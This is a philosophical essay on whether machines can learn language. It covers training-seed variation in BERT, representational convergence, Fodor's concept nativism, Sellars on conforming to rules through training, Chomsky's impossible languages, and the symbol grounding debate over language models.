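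If understanding a sentence includes knowing what follows from it, these copies differed in linguistic competence and not just in the mechanisms behind it. Someone who was told that the doctor had visited the lawyer, and concluded that the lawyer must have visited the doctor, would not have understood the sentence. The standard test did not reveal the difference because its examples came from the same source as the training examples, where the shortcut usually worked.

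Here almost identical learners acquired different abilities from the same lessons, which is nearly the reverse of Brandom's addition course, where different lessons brought different pupils to the same ability. McCoy and colleagues contrast BERT with children, who hear very different things as they grow up but tend to arrive at similar generalisations about their language.

### Later training runs

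BERT is old, and McCoy and colleagues repeated only the last stage of its training, on one narrow task. More recent studies have repeated the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. For *PolyPythias* (2025), researchers trained 45 new language models in five sizes, the largest with 410 million weights, varying the initial weights and the order of the text. Training went much the same way in all but a few runs.

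Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities from training runs with different random seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. This second convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. Predictions agreed more reliably for common tokens and function words such as "the" and "of" than for rare tokens and content words.

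*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three training runs on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence was grammatical. The gap between the best and worst runs averaged just 0.061 on the study's scale. It was 0.177 for one construction, but the models chose the grammatical sentence there only about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Chance seems to make less difference when language models have more text and more weights, so we can't assume that every model's abilities depend on luck as much as those of the 100 copies of BERT. But the copies of BERT also agreed about ordinary text, and we could not tell from that how they would handle the sentences about the doctor and the lawyer. The newer runs also differ most where the models are weakest. To find out whether these runs share an ability, researchers would have to test them all on sentences for which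 the likely shortcuts give the wrong answer.

### Do networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much bolder claim that networks with different designs and different training are coming to represent the world in the same way. Suppose a vision model processes photographs of a cat, a dog and a truck, and a language model processes captions for them. Each model turns each item into a long list of numbers, and we can measure how far apart that model's lists are. If both models place the cat nearer to the dog than to the truck, their distances match to that extent, even if their lists look nothing alike. Huh and colleagues found that these distances match more closely between larger vision and language models. They suggest that the models are heading towards a shared statistical model of reality.

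Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reply that the usual measures of similarity rise as networks get bigger, whether or not the networks have more in common. They estimated how much similarity would arise by chance if the items were mismatched, for example if a photograph of a cat were paired with the caption for a truck, and corrected the scores accordingly. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The models still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how close they were.

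Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself can remove the overall convergence because of how it treats the best match among a network's many layers. They consider the question still open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more philosophical objection: even if two models arrange their items alike, we need an account of what makes an arrangement *about* cats and dogs before we can say that the models represent the same things.

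Agreement about neighbours is currently the best-supported part of the hypothesis, but it is compatible with a lot of variety in mechanism. Zhong and colleagues described the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of using the same circle, so networks could arrange the numbers identically and still add them differently. Networks that agree about neighbours could also differ in ability. A model that arranged sentences by topic would put "The doctor visited the lawyer" right next to "The lawyer visited the doctor", whether or not it wrongly treated one as implying the other.

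If the bolder claim were true, networks would provide fewer examples of one ability with many realisers. If anything, that would strengthen the case that machines could talk, because it would suggest that what a learner ends up with depends more on what it learns about than on what it is made of. However, the evidence so far compares networks only with each other, and people might still be different.

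### Many mechanisms in one network

Different mechanisms can also exist side by side in a single network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses this in arguing that language models have the kind of understanding that Wittgenstein said consists in "seeing connections". The paper distinguishes three levels. A model has *conceptual* understanding if it connects the many ways one thing can appear, such as different descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding if it connects facts about things and tracks changes. It has *principled* understanding if it finds a rule that connects many facts.

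Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a rule is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. At first it memorised the sums it was shown and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it began to get almost all the new sums right. Beckmann and Queloz explain this by the Clock method, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues now say that networks of this type don't use it. Even if Beckmann and Queloz are wrong about the method, their case for principled understanding survives, because it requires only that the network found some general method and stopped relying on a list of memorised sums.

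Large language models are much less tidy. Beckmann and Queloz say that these models usually solve a problem with several *parallel mechanisms*, none of which would be good enough alone. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is about 92 and another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they produce 95. When the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make sports in general more likely answers, while the name makes basketball more likely. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello seems to track the board with a patchwork of rules, some of which apply to only one square.

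Some critics think such a collection of tricks cannot amount to understanding, because understanding something deeply means explaining a lot with a few principles. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because they can keep so little in mind at once. A language model has no such limit, so a thousand rough rules may work just as well for it. They conclude that we should stop asking whether language models understand and instead investigate how their "strange minds" work.

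Their reply is good as far as it goes. A woman who adds 36 and 59 by estimating and then checking the last digit can add, and having five other tricks would not make her worse at it. The rough rules are also quite unlike the entries in Block's lookup machine, because they combine to solve sums that nobody has stored.

But the yes-or-no question is still worth asking about particular abilities, because some collections of tricks work in all the relevant cases and others only in the usual ones. Beckmann and Queloz cite a circuit that researchers found in language models. It follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms, which respond to content, can override it. A model is therefore less likely to accept the valid argument that if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions. People also hesitate over valid arguments with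 absurd conclusions, so an occasional mistake doesn't mean that someone cannot reason. But a model that always went by plausibility would lack the ability to work out what follows from what, however many mechanisms it had.

### Differences of realiser and differences of ability

For an ability like addition, two systems differ only in realiser if they would give the same answers in every case the ability covers, including untried ones. Otherwise, they differ in ability. There are only 3,481 sums modulo 59, so we can check them all. Two networks that get every sum right have the same ability, whether they use the Clock, the Pizza or the torus. Because the Pizza's correct answer has only a narrow lead when the numbers are nearly opposite, adding noise to the network might cause mistakes. It would then still be adding, but less reliably.

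The copies of BERT differed in ability, because knowing what follows from a sentence includes knowing what does not follow when its subject and object are swapped. They scored equally on the standard test because it included too few of the cases in which they differed. Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 and a schoolchild's method are different realisers of the same ability if Claude's works for any sum the child could do. If it failed on longer numbers that the child could add, Claude would have a narrower ability.

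We can test a model on every sum modulo 59 but not on every sentence, so a functionalist has a reason to care about mechanisms even though she doesn't require a speaker to have any particular one. If we know that a model treats a sentence as a bag of words, ignoring their order, we know to test it by rearranging the words. Mechanisms also matter to her when she asks whether a system has beliefs. Block's lookup machine would answer sensibly without believing anything, so some differences in internal organisation affect whether a system has beliefs, not just how those beliefs are realised.

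These results only modestly support the argument that a machine might learn to speak without the abilities children use to do so. A supporting example must show two learners acquiring the same ability by different means. The copies of BERT did not acquire the same ability, and the networks with fixed and ordinary attention may have used the same means. The network with the torus is a better example, though a mild one, because it learned to add while keeping separate the two numbers that the other networks combined.

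## Whether a learner must already understand something to be trained

Learners may use different abilities during training, but a critic of talking machines could say that they must all already understand something. If a child has to understand something before anyone can train her to speak, and a new network understands nothing, then no training could teach the network to speak. This objection is about training itself, unlike Brandom's argument from belief updating, which was about algorithms.

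### Fodor's argument about hypotheses

Fodor gave the objection its most general form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, explain it with the kind of experiment he had in mind. A woman sorts cards into those that are "flurg" and those that are not, and after each card the experimenter tells her whether she is right. She guesses that the flurg cards are the ones with circles, calls a red circle flurg and learns that she is wrong. After more cards she correctly concludes that the flurg cards are the green ones. But she could reach this conclusion only because she already had the concept of green, so the experiment taught her a new word for it rather than a new concept.

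Fodor thought that all word learning was like this:

1. To learn what a word means is to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and test it against examples.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis only if she has the concepts needed to state it.
3. A correct hypothesis about a word has to express what the word expresses.
4. So before she learns a word, she can already express its meaning in thought.
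5. So anyone who learns a first language already has an inner language that is at least as expressive.

This inner language is the *language of thought*, or Mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes Mentalese as having words for whales and mammals, which combine into a sentence that means that whales are mammals. Fodor could not say that we learn Mentalese, since we would need another language to learn it in. He held that it is innate, and he compared us to computers. A computer needs a compiler to translate a programming language, but it can run its own machine code directly because engineers built it to do so.

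In 1975 Fodor seemed to allow that people could build new concepts out of old ones. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) give the example of *fierljeppen*, a Dutch sport in which competitors jump onto a pole in a canal and try to land as far away as they can on the other side. Anyone who has the concepts of a canal, a pole and jumping can combine them into the concept of *fierljeppen*.

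By 1981 Fodor had concluded that hardly any everyday concepts can be broken down into simpler ones in this way. Painting a thing must involve more than covering it with paint, because an explosion at a paint factory could cover the bystanders without painting them. Adding that a person must do the covering doesn't help, since someone who kicks over a bucket and covers his shoes has not painted them. Nor does adding that the person must do it deliberately. Michelangelo deliberately covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. If the concept of painting has no parts, nobody can build it from parts, and Fodor inferred that it must be innate. He thought the same of the concept of a carburettor. In 2008 he went further and denied that we can learn even complex concepts, because anyone who wonders whether the invented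 word "flurg" applies to things that are green or triangular is already thinking of them as green or triangular.

Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared us for carburettors. This is a good reason to think Fodor's conclusion is false, but, as Laurence and Margolis complain, it does not identify the mistake in his reasoning.

The first step is the most doubtful. People learn to shoot free throws without forming hypotheses, and they may acquire some concepts that way too. Rule and Piantadosi summarise a suggestion by Laurence and Margolis about how a girl might acquire the concept of a dog. Young children tend to sort things by shape and to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature. When the girl meets her first dog, its unfamiliar shape prompts her mind to set up a new symbol. As she meets more dogs, the connection strengthens until dogs reliably bring the symbol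 to mind. She never needs to think that the symbol stands for dogs. Laurence and Margolis offer this as an illustration, not a finished theory.

Fodor's reply to stories of this kind was that they might not describe learning at all. In principle, a blow to the head could give someone a new concept, and the sight of a swan could give someone the concept of Saturn. Nobody would call either case learning, because the experience does nothing to support the resulting concept. Hypothesis testing was the only process Fodor could think of in which experience does support the result.

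In his reply, he reasonably requires a rival account to describe a learner who states no hypothesis but still acquires something that fits the examples because of what the examples were.

### The child in a strange country

Wittgenstein had already criticised an account of the learner similar to Fodor's. In the *Confessions*, St Augustine recalls learning to speak by watching his elders, working out from their gestures which things their sounds named, and then using those sounds to express his own wishes. Wittgenstein (1958), in *Philosophical Investigations*, remarks that Augustine describes the child as if it had arrived in a strange country, "as if it already had a language, only not this one". When a local points at three brown dogs and utters a word, a foreign visitor can ask herself whether it means "dog", "brown" or "three". A baby who could ask herself this would already be able to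 think, and would only need to translate her thoughts into the local language.

Wittgenstein criticised Augustine for describing the child as if it were a visitor to a strange country. Fodor accepted the description and said that Augustine was right, so quoting the passage does not settle which of them is correct. Someone who agrees with Wittgenstein has to explain how a child could learn without thinking as a visitor does.

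Wittgenstein's answer was training. He imagines a tribe whose children learn words as part of learning to do things. A teacher points to a slab and says "slab", and the children learn to fetch one. Wittgenstein does not call the pointing a definition, because the child cannot yet ask what anything is called. He adds that pointing matters because human beings happen to learn that way, and "not because it could not be imagined otherwise", which leaves room for learners of other kinds. But in a 2007 paper on Brandom, Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that Wittgenstein never explains intelligibly how training could teach anything to "a creature that doesn't already have a mind".

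Wilfrid Sellars, the American philosopher on whose work Brandom builds, found a related difficulty in the idea that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. Suppose English has a rule that speakers should call a thing "red" only if it is red. A parrot could conform to the rule by accident or habit, but to *obey* it, a speaker has to understand it and act on it. A child would therefore have to understand the sentence that states the rule. If she also learned the language of that sentence by obeying rules, she would first have to understand a further language, and so on without end.

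Fodor ends this regress by proposing an innate language, while Sellars denies that the child is obeying the rules when she starts learning.

### Conforming to a rule before grasping it

Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, distinguishes what someone *ought to do* from what *ought to be* the case. For example, it ought to be the case that a guide dog stops at the kerb. The dog doesn't understand this rule, but its trainer does, and he concludes that he ought to reward the dog for stopping. The dog comes to conform to the rule because the trainer acts on that conclusion.

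On Sellars's account, parents know that a child ought to say "red" when she sees something red, so they smile when she says it of a tomato and correct her when she says it of a lime. Their reactions strengthen her tendency to say "red" of red things and weaken her tendency to say it of other things. At this stage she says the right things without knowing that they are right.

The tendencies must include more than naming. A speaker must also move from one sentence to another that follows from it, and raise her hand after candidly saying "I will now raise my hand". Sellars thinks that what speakers avoid saying matters even more than what they say. If a man utters "It is not raining" but, in a serious mood, would just as readily utter "It is raining and it is not raining", he has only made sounds, without saying that it isn't raining.

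Until a child has enough of these tendencies, adults count her noises as words "only by courtesy and anticipation". Later she learns to talk about language, saying that her brother used the wrong word or that something doesn't follow, and eventually she can correct herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Sellars also uses this account to explain how a system of beliefs can start when every belief depends on others for its content. A child picks up the habits one at a time through ordinary causes, and once she has enough of them, suitably connected, it becomes right to describe her as knowing things and having reasons. In his later work Sellars also allowed that animals can pass from smoke here to fire nearby without having any general principle about smoke, so a child need not begin with an empty mind.

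This resolves the regress of rules, but a supporter of Fodor will ask how a child who has learned to call a tomato "red" comes to apply the word to a red sock. The tomato is also round, so when her parents praise her for calling it "red", they are equally praising her for applying the word to something round. She has to generalise by colour rather than shape, and Fodor would say that this choice is a hypothesis.

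The child does have to generalise in a particular way, but so does a pigeon. A pigeon that has learned to peck at green things will peck at a green thing it has never seen before, because its eyes and brain make it easy to generalise that way. This tendency is neither true nor false, and the pigeon can't draw any conclusions from it. The child also needs a tendency to treat certain things alike, but Fodor's argument does not show that this tendency must be a thought.

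Sellars's account is also limited because its trainers already speak. It explains how a language passes from parents to children but cannot explain where the first speakers came from. Sellars notes that natural selection can also produce patterns of behaviour that nobody intended, such as the dances of bees. If so, the process that shapes a learner need not involve anyone who understands the rules, although human children normally have help from people who do.

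### Whether babies are trained

The philosopher Sebastian Rödl thinks the idea of training misdescribes infancy and how parents and babies interact. In *Training, Transformation and Education*, Bakhurst (2015) considers this criticism as a threat to John McDowell, who wrote that human beings "are born mere animals" and become thinkers mainly by learning a language. McDowell calls the ability to use concepts *second nature* because it is part of a mature human being's nature, although nobody is born with it. If babies are mere animals, something other than reason has to turn them into thinkers, and training is the usual candidate.

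Bakhurst agrees with Rödl about training but doesn't think this refutes McDowell. Drawing on two psychologists, he thinks McDowell can keep the transformation if he gives the child a more active part in it. Lev Vygotsky described a baby who stretches towards something she can't reach, and whose mother sees this and fetches it. In time the baby stretches out her hand as a signal to her mother, and the failed attempt to grasp has become pointing. Michael Tomasello found that children start to share goals and attention with a particular partner at around their first birthday, but are comfortable with a group's norms and conventions only from about the age of three. Bakhurst says that negotiation, rather than training, characterises the earlier stage.

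He is probably right about babies. A one-year-old who pushes the spoon away and points at the biscuit tin does as much as her father to settle what they are dealing with. Brandom's account of training can perhaps cover this case, since he describes training only as a cycle of stimulus, response, reaction and changed disposition. But if the child and her father both respond and both change, it is unclear which of them is the trainer.

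Rödl's criticism also suggests a better answer than Fodor's to the question of what a learner must already have. She may need an interest in other people and in what they are attending to, rather than a language. In that case she understands something, in a modest sense, before she can speak. Bakhurst argues that McDowell can accept this because he uses "intentional" in a demanding sense that involves concepts and self-consciousness. McDowell can still grant that babies and apes represent a situation to themselves and consider what to do about it.

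A network has no such interest when its training begins. That would rule it out as a learner only if every possible learner needed one, and we cannot establish that by observing babies. Bakhurst discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's suggestion that the development of autistic children is "non-Vygotskian". If Hacking is right, some human beings come to language with less of the early give and take that Vygotsky described. This is weak evidence about machines, because these children also grow up among people who talk to them and look after them, but it makes it harder to treat Vygotsky's route as the only one.

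### A network with random weights

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers. The network contains no explicit hypotheses, and nothing in it represents dogs or green things. Yet Rule and Piantadosi point out that Fodor's reasoning seems to apply to it too. The network's design determines which functions its weights could compute, and training selects one of these functions without adding to them.

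Suppose a single unit receives two numbers for each card. The first is 1 if the card is green and 0 if it is red, and the second is 1 if the card shows a triangle and 0 if it shows a circle. The unit multiplies these by two weights, *g* and *t*, adds a constant *c*, and answers "flurg" if the total is above 0. If the random starting values are *g* = 0.3, *t* = −0.8 and *c* = 0.1, the unit calls a card flurg whenever it shows a circle.

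This time, "flurg" means green or triangular. After each mistake, a simple rule moves the constant and the weight of any input that was 1 by 0.5 in the direction that would have helped. If the cards are shown in the order below in every round, the unit makes nine mistakes in the first five rounds and none after that. It finishes with *g* = 0.8, *t* = 0.7 and *c* = −0.4.

| Card | Total before training | Answer | Total after training | Answer |
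|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0.1 | Flurg | −0.4 | Not flurg |
| Green circle | 0.4 | Flurg | 0.4 | Flurg |
| Red triangle | −0.7 | Not flurg | 0.3 | Flurg |
| Green triangle | −0.4 | Not flurg | 1.1 | Flurg |

This unit meets Fodor's condition, though nobody would say that it understands anything. It never contained a statement that flurg things are green or triangular, and it didn't sort the cards that way until the ninth correction. Unlike the effect of a blow to the head, the effect of the training depended on what "flurg" meant. If it had meant green *and* triangular, the unit would have made different mistakes, and the same rule would have led it to different weights.

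Fodor was right, however, that the unit's design limits what it can learn. No training could get this unit to pick out the cards that are green or triangular but not both. It rejects the red circle only if *c* is 0 or less, and it accepts the green circle and the red triangle only if *g* + *c* and *t* + *c* are both above 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives *g* + *t* + 2*c* > 0, so *g* + *t* + *c* is greater than −*c*, which is at least 0. The unit therefore has to accept the green triangle too. A network with a second layer of units can learn to reject it, but that is a different design, which can learn a wider range of classifications.

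The example also makes the unit's task easier by supplying "green" and "triangular" as inputs. A language model receives only the identity and order of the tokens and has to develop its own features between input and output. Fodor could reply that the model still has an innate stock, but at a lower level, in the operations that its units perform.

That may be so, but being able to represent something after training is different from representing it already. A blank exercise book limits what anyone can write in it, but it doesn't already contain every essay that would fit. Fodor's argument requires the learner to represent a hypothesis in order to test it, and a network does not represent the weights it might one day have.

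The philosopher Georges Rey defends Fodor by separating two kinds of expressive power. On his view, learning can increase the expressive power a mind has ready for use, but not its "semantic" power, meaning what its system of representation could express in principle. Rule and Piantadosi reply that the notion of innateness behind this is vacuous. They think humans probably have no theoretical expressive power left to gain, but that learning makes a real difference to what people can actually think because time and memory are limited.

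Fodor's supporters could describe each setting of the weights as a hypothesis that the training procedure tests. But the rule for the cards used only whether an answer was wrong and in which direction. If this counts as forming and testing hypotheses, a learner can form a hypothesis without having the concepts to state it, and the second step of Fodor's argument is false. If it doesn't count, the network learns in some other way, and the first step is false. When applied to a network, Fodor's argument shifts from what a learner understands to what it could come to compute. Its point about computing is true but gives no reason to think that training can't produce a speaker.

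Fodor's last account of how we get our concepts also gives the critic too little support. In 2008 he proposed that people first learn a stereotype, say of a typical dog, and that the brain then locks on to the property of being a dog. He described this second stage as a non-rational process, something that "our sort of brain tissue just does". If he was right, we can't tell in advance by reasoning, even from functionalism, whether silicon would do it too. But a learner who acquires concepts like this doesn't have to understand them beforehand. In *Learning Matters* (2011), Margolis and Laurence reject the claim that made Fodor look for such a process, and argue that people do learn concepts.

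Sellars's account fits a language model better. The people who wrote the training text mostly used words as speakers of their language ought to, and the model comes to conform to their habits without grasping any rule. It also learns what to avoid, because the probabilities of all the possible next tokens add up to 1, so each update that makes the actual token more likely makes the others together less likely. But until people rank the model's answers, nobody acts as Sellars's parents do, knowing the rules and reacting to the learner. The writers did not know that they were teaching. Whether a model could acquire the first of Sellars's patterns, responding to red things with "red", depends on how words connect with the world.

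### How much a learner has to start with

Even if a learner needs no prior understanding, it may need a good deal of innate structure. Young indigo buntings, a species of migratory songbird, learn to navigate by watching the night sky. Rule and Piantadosi report that a bunting that never sees the sky never learns, and that one raised in a planetarium with the wrong stars can navigate wrongly for the rest of its life. A bird must have very specialised innate structure to learn so much from looking at stars, but we need not suppose that it has hypotheses about them.

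The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without some innate structure to help them, an argument known as the *poverty of the stimulus*. He also holds that this structure makes some imaginable languages impossible for us to learn. In a 2023 newspaper essay, "The False Promise of ChatGPT", he objected that language models lack this structure and cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones.

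Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, tested this on small networks. They altered English to make two impossible languages, one in which every sentence runs backwards and one in which the position of the negative depends on whether the sentence has an odd or even number of words. Such a rule might turn "The baker sells bread" into "Not the baker sells bread", but "The old baker sells bread" into "The old baker sells bread not". No known human language has a rule like this. Wang and Ma trained separate copies of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on ordinary English and on each altered version. They did the same with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They ran everything twice, once on simple program-generated sentences and once on BabyLM, a collection of text compiled to resemble what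 children hear.

GPT-2 did best on ordinary English. Its final *loss*, a measure of prediction error, was up to 2.25 times as high on the reversed sentences. If the loss on English were 1, for example, the model would typically have given the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent at 2.25. The counting rule clearly worsened GPT-2's performance on the generated sentences but had little effect with BabyLM. The LSTMs did about equally well on all three languages. Wang and Ma also report that an earlier study by Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 did worse as the languages became more impossible.

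The large gap for reversed text is puzzling because reversing a sentence destroys no information. The probability of "good morning" is the same whether we start from how common "good" is and ask what comes after it, or start from "morning" and ask what comes before. So as long as the words stay whole, a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions. The difference must come from the network or from details of the experiment, such as the length of training or how the text was cut into tokens. Wang and Ma trained each model only once per language, and they warn that their results need repeating.

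If the results hold up, they count against Chomsky's claim that networks learn possible and impossible languages equally well, at least for GPT-2. They don't show that GPT-2 has anything like the restriction he finds in people, because learning ordinary English more easily is different from being unable to learn the other languages. The counting rule is also the better example of what he means by an impossible language, and GPT-2 learned it with almost no difficulty on the more natural text.

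Who is right hardly matters, though, to whether a machine can learn a language. A woman who could learn backwards English as easily as French would be very unusual, but she would still speak French. Chomsky's objection, if it succeeds, shows that a network is a poor model of a child, not that it cannot learn a human language.

The poverty of the stimulus is a more practical worry. The larger version of BabyLM has about 100 million words, around as many as a child might hear by her early teens. Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that the largest version of Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly 20,000 times as much. Perhaps networks can learn with less built-in structure than children because they have so much more text.

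Some evidence suggests that a learner can discover grammatical structure without innate knowledge of grammar. Wang and Ma cite work from 2001 in which simple recurrent networks learned the structure of relative clauses, and a 2011 study by Perfors and colleagues in which a statistical learner with only general powers of inference identified phrases nested inside other phrases. Perfors and colleagues say we should ask what a learner must *know* in advance to narrow down its hypotheses, not what it must be able to represent. Their learner chooses between hypotheses, as Fodor's does, so it illustrates his picture of learning better than a neural network would. But a learner can have a grammar available to consider without knowing that it is the right one.

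The BabyLM results do not show that GPT-2 learned grammar from as many words as a child hears. A model can predict text well and still confuse "the doctor who visited the lawyer" with "the lawyer who visited the doctor". Finding out how much a network can do without the structure that children have would require testing models on such sentences after training them on no more words than a child hears. Regardless of the result, GPT-2 and the LSTM already differed in what was easy for them when their weights were random and neither understood any words.

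## Whether training on text can connect words to the world

A child who learns to call tomatoes red usually has a tomato in front of her. A language model in the first stage of its training gets the word "red" and the words around it, but nothing red. Many critics conclude from this difference that such training can give a model any number of habits of using words but can't make the words mean anything, because meaning connects language with something outside it. Unlike Fodor's argument about learning, which requires the learner to understand something beforehand, this objection concerns what the training leaves out.

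### Three things that might be missing

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known version in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese characters. He looks up the shapes in the book and copies out the shapes it prescribes. His replies read like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of them mean. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too responds only to the shapes of symbols. He concluded that "no program, by itself, is sufficient for intentionality", where *intentionality* means being about something.

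Functionalists usually reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. But he would still be doing the job of a computer's chips. We don't expect chips to understand what a program is for, so his not understanding Chinese is weak evidence that the system doesn't. This doesn't show that the system does understand, however. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that Searle's conclusion also depends on the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics, which Søgaard regards as an empirical claim that may be false.

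Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, described the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry sends her to more characters she can't read. Harnad asked how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, and not just to the people who interpret it. He thought at least some of the symbols had to be connected to the things they stand for, and that a machine might acquire such a connection by, for example, learning to recognise horses by sight. Searle would not have accepted this remedy, because he held that if some of the slips came from a camera, the man would only have more symbols to look up.

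Bender and Koller (2020) apply the objection to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It can chat convincingly, but it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. When the islander says that a bear is chasing her and asks what weapon she could make from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

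Bender and Koller use *form* to mean the observable side of language, such as marks, sounds or bytes. They define *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Text provides only the form in this relation, so they conclude that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

They use the story to make two claims. The first is that the octopus will fail when something unusual happens. As a prediction about language models, this has not held up well, since chatbots readily give sensible advice about bears and sticks. However, chatbots have read a great deal about both, while the octopus had heard only two people's conversations. The second claim is that even an octopus that never failed would not mean coconuts by "coconut". No success in conversation could refute that, so a reply has to challenge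 the account of meaning behind it.

### Meaning as inferential role

One reply denies that meaning is basically a relation between words and things. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that Brandom's account of meaning suits language models better than the more common view that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it would be true. As an answer to Bender and Koller, inferentialism needs three premises:

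1. What a sentence means depends on its inferential role, under norms that speakers hold each other to.
2. Text contains enough evidence of these roles for a learner to pick them up.
3. A trained model uses sentences in accordance with these roles, and does not merely produce text that looks as though it did.

The second premise is plausible, because people write down their arguments, objections and corrections all the time. Millière and Buckner report a related point by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear object in the world. Nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, so an octopus that had tapped enough cables could know as much about them as anyone does.

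Arai and Tsugawa's case for the first premise is less persuasive. They reject the truth-conditional view of language models partly because it would imply that the models' sentences have no meaning, which they find counterintuitive. But Bender and Koller believe that the sentences have no meaning. Arai and Tsugawa are more persuasive when they say that Brandom explains content by public norms before he discusses private mental states. An inferentialist can therefore discuss what a model's sentences mean without first deciding whether the model has intentions.

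Inferentialism also has an internal difficulty. For Sellars, speaking includes responding to what one perceives and acting on what one says. Millière and Buckner note that Block likewise placed a concept's role between sensory input and behaviour. A model that takes in and produces only text has the part of this role that connects words to one another, but not the parts that connect them to perception and action. The missing parts hardly matter for "therefore", but they include most of what a child first learns about "red".

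An inferentialist can reply that the model still has part of the competence. It can learn that whatever is red is coloured and that nothing is both red and green all over. A woman blind from birth knows these things too, and it would be odd to say that she doesn't understand "red". But she can also pick up a tomato, ask her brother what colour it is and act on his answer. The model can't see red things, and it also lacks her connection with particular ones.

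Whether the third premise is true depends on the model. The copies of BERT that mixed up the doctor and the lawyer had been trained on plenty of text but had not learned the inferential roles of such simple sentences.

### Borrowing a word's reference

*Externalists* accept that words have to connect with things, but deny that each speaker has to make the connection for herself. The American philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, when in fact Richard Dedekind had them first. These people are still talking about Peano when they use his name, so they have a false belief about him rather than a true one about Dedekind. On Kripke's account, someone gave Peano the name, and it passed from speaker to speaker until it reached people who know almost nothing about him.

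Millière and Buckner describe how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. The training text comes from people who used its words to refer to things, so the words already have referents when they reach the model. Similarly, the octopus got the signal "coconut" from people who had handled coconuts. If it can join their chain of use, it refers to coconuts when it sends the signal back.

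Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can join the chain of speakers who pass on a name. Kripke required a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Steffen Koch thinks the model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build models to continue earlier patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, pointing out that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to cultural technologies whose products inherit their meaning from human writing. But they note that models seem able to make up new names, for instance for part of a picture they have just drawn in typed characters. This is a problem for their view, because no earlier writer used such a name for that part. They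 suggest crediting a model with the necessary intentions if doing so best explains its behaviour.

Externalists may be right that a model's sentences are about things in the world, but this doesn't show that the model uses them as a speaker does. If a photocopier reproduces a page about Napoleon, the name on the copy refers to Napoleon even though the photocopier isn't referring to anyone.

Rhee (2026) similarly objects in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that a historical chain doesn't explain how inherited reference guides what a model goes on to do. Rhee suggests that we judge whether other people are referring to something by their *referential profile*, which includes the distinctions they draw, the corrections they accept and their ability to return to the same subject later. A model that distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas has part of such a profile, unlike a photocopier.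 Rhee concludes that language models may have derivative reference, which depends on what people have done with words.

### Where the camps divide

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions. He uses *inferential semantics* to mean a grasp of how pieces of text relate to each other, and *referential semantics* to mean a grasp of what they are about.

| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? |
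|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure mirrors the world |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because its words come from people who use them to refer |
| 5 | Yes | Only for chatbots that have learned from human feedback |

He assigns the first position to Searle and to Bender and Koller, and the second to Piantadosi and Hill. He had defended the third himself. He assigns the fourth to Mandelkern, Linzen and Koch, and the fifth to Patrick Butlin and to Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière.

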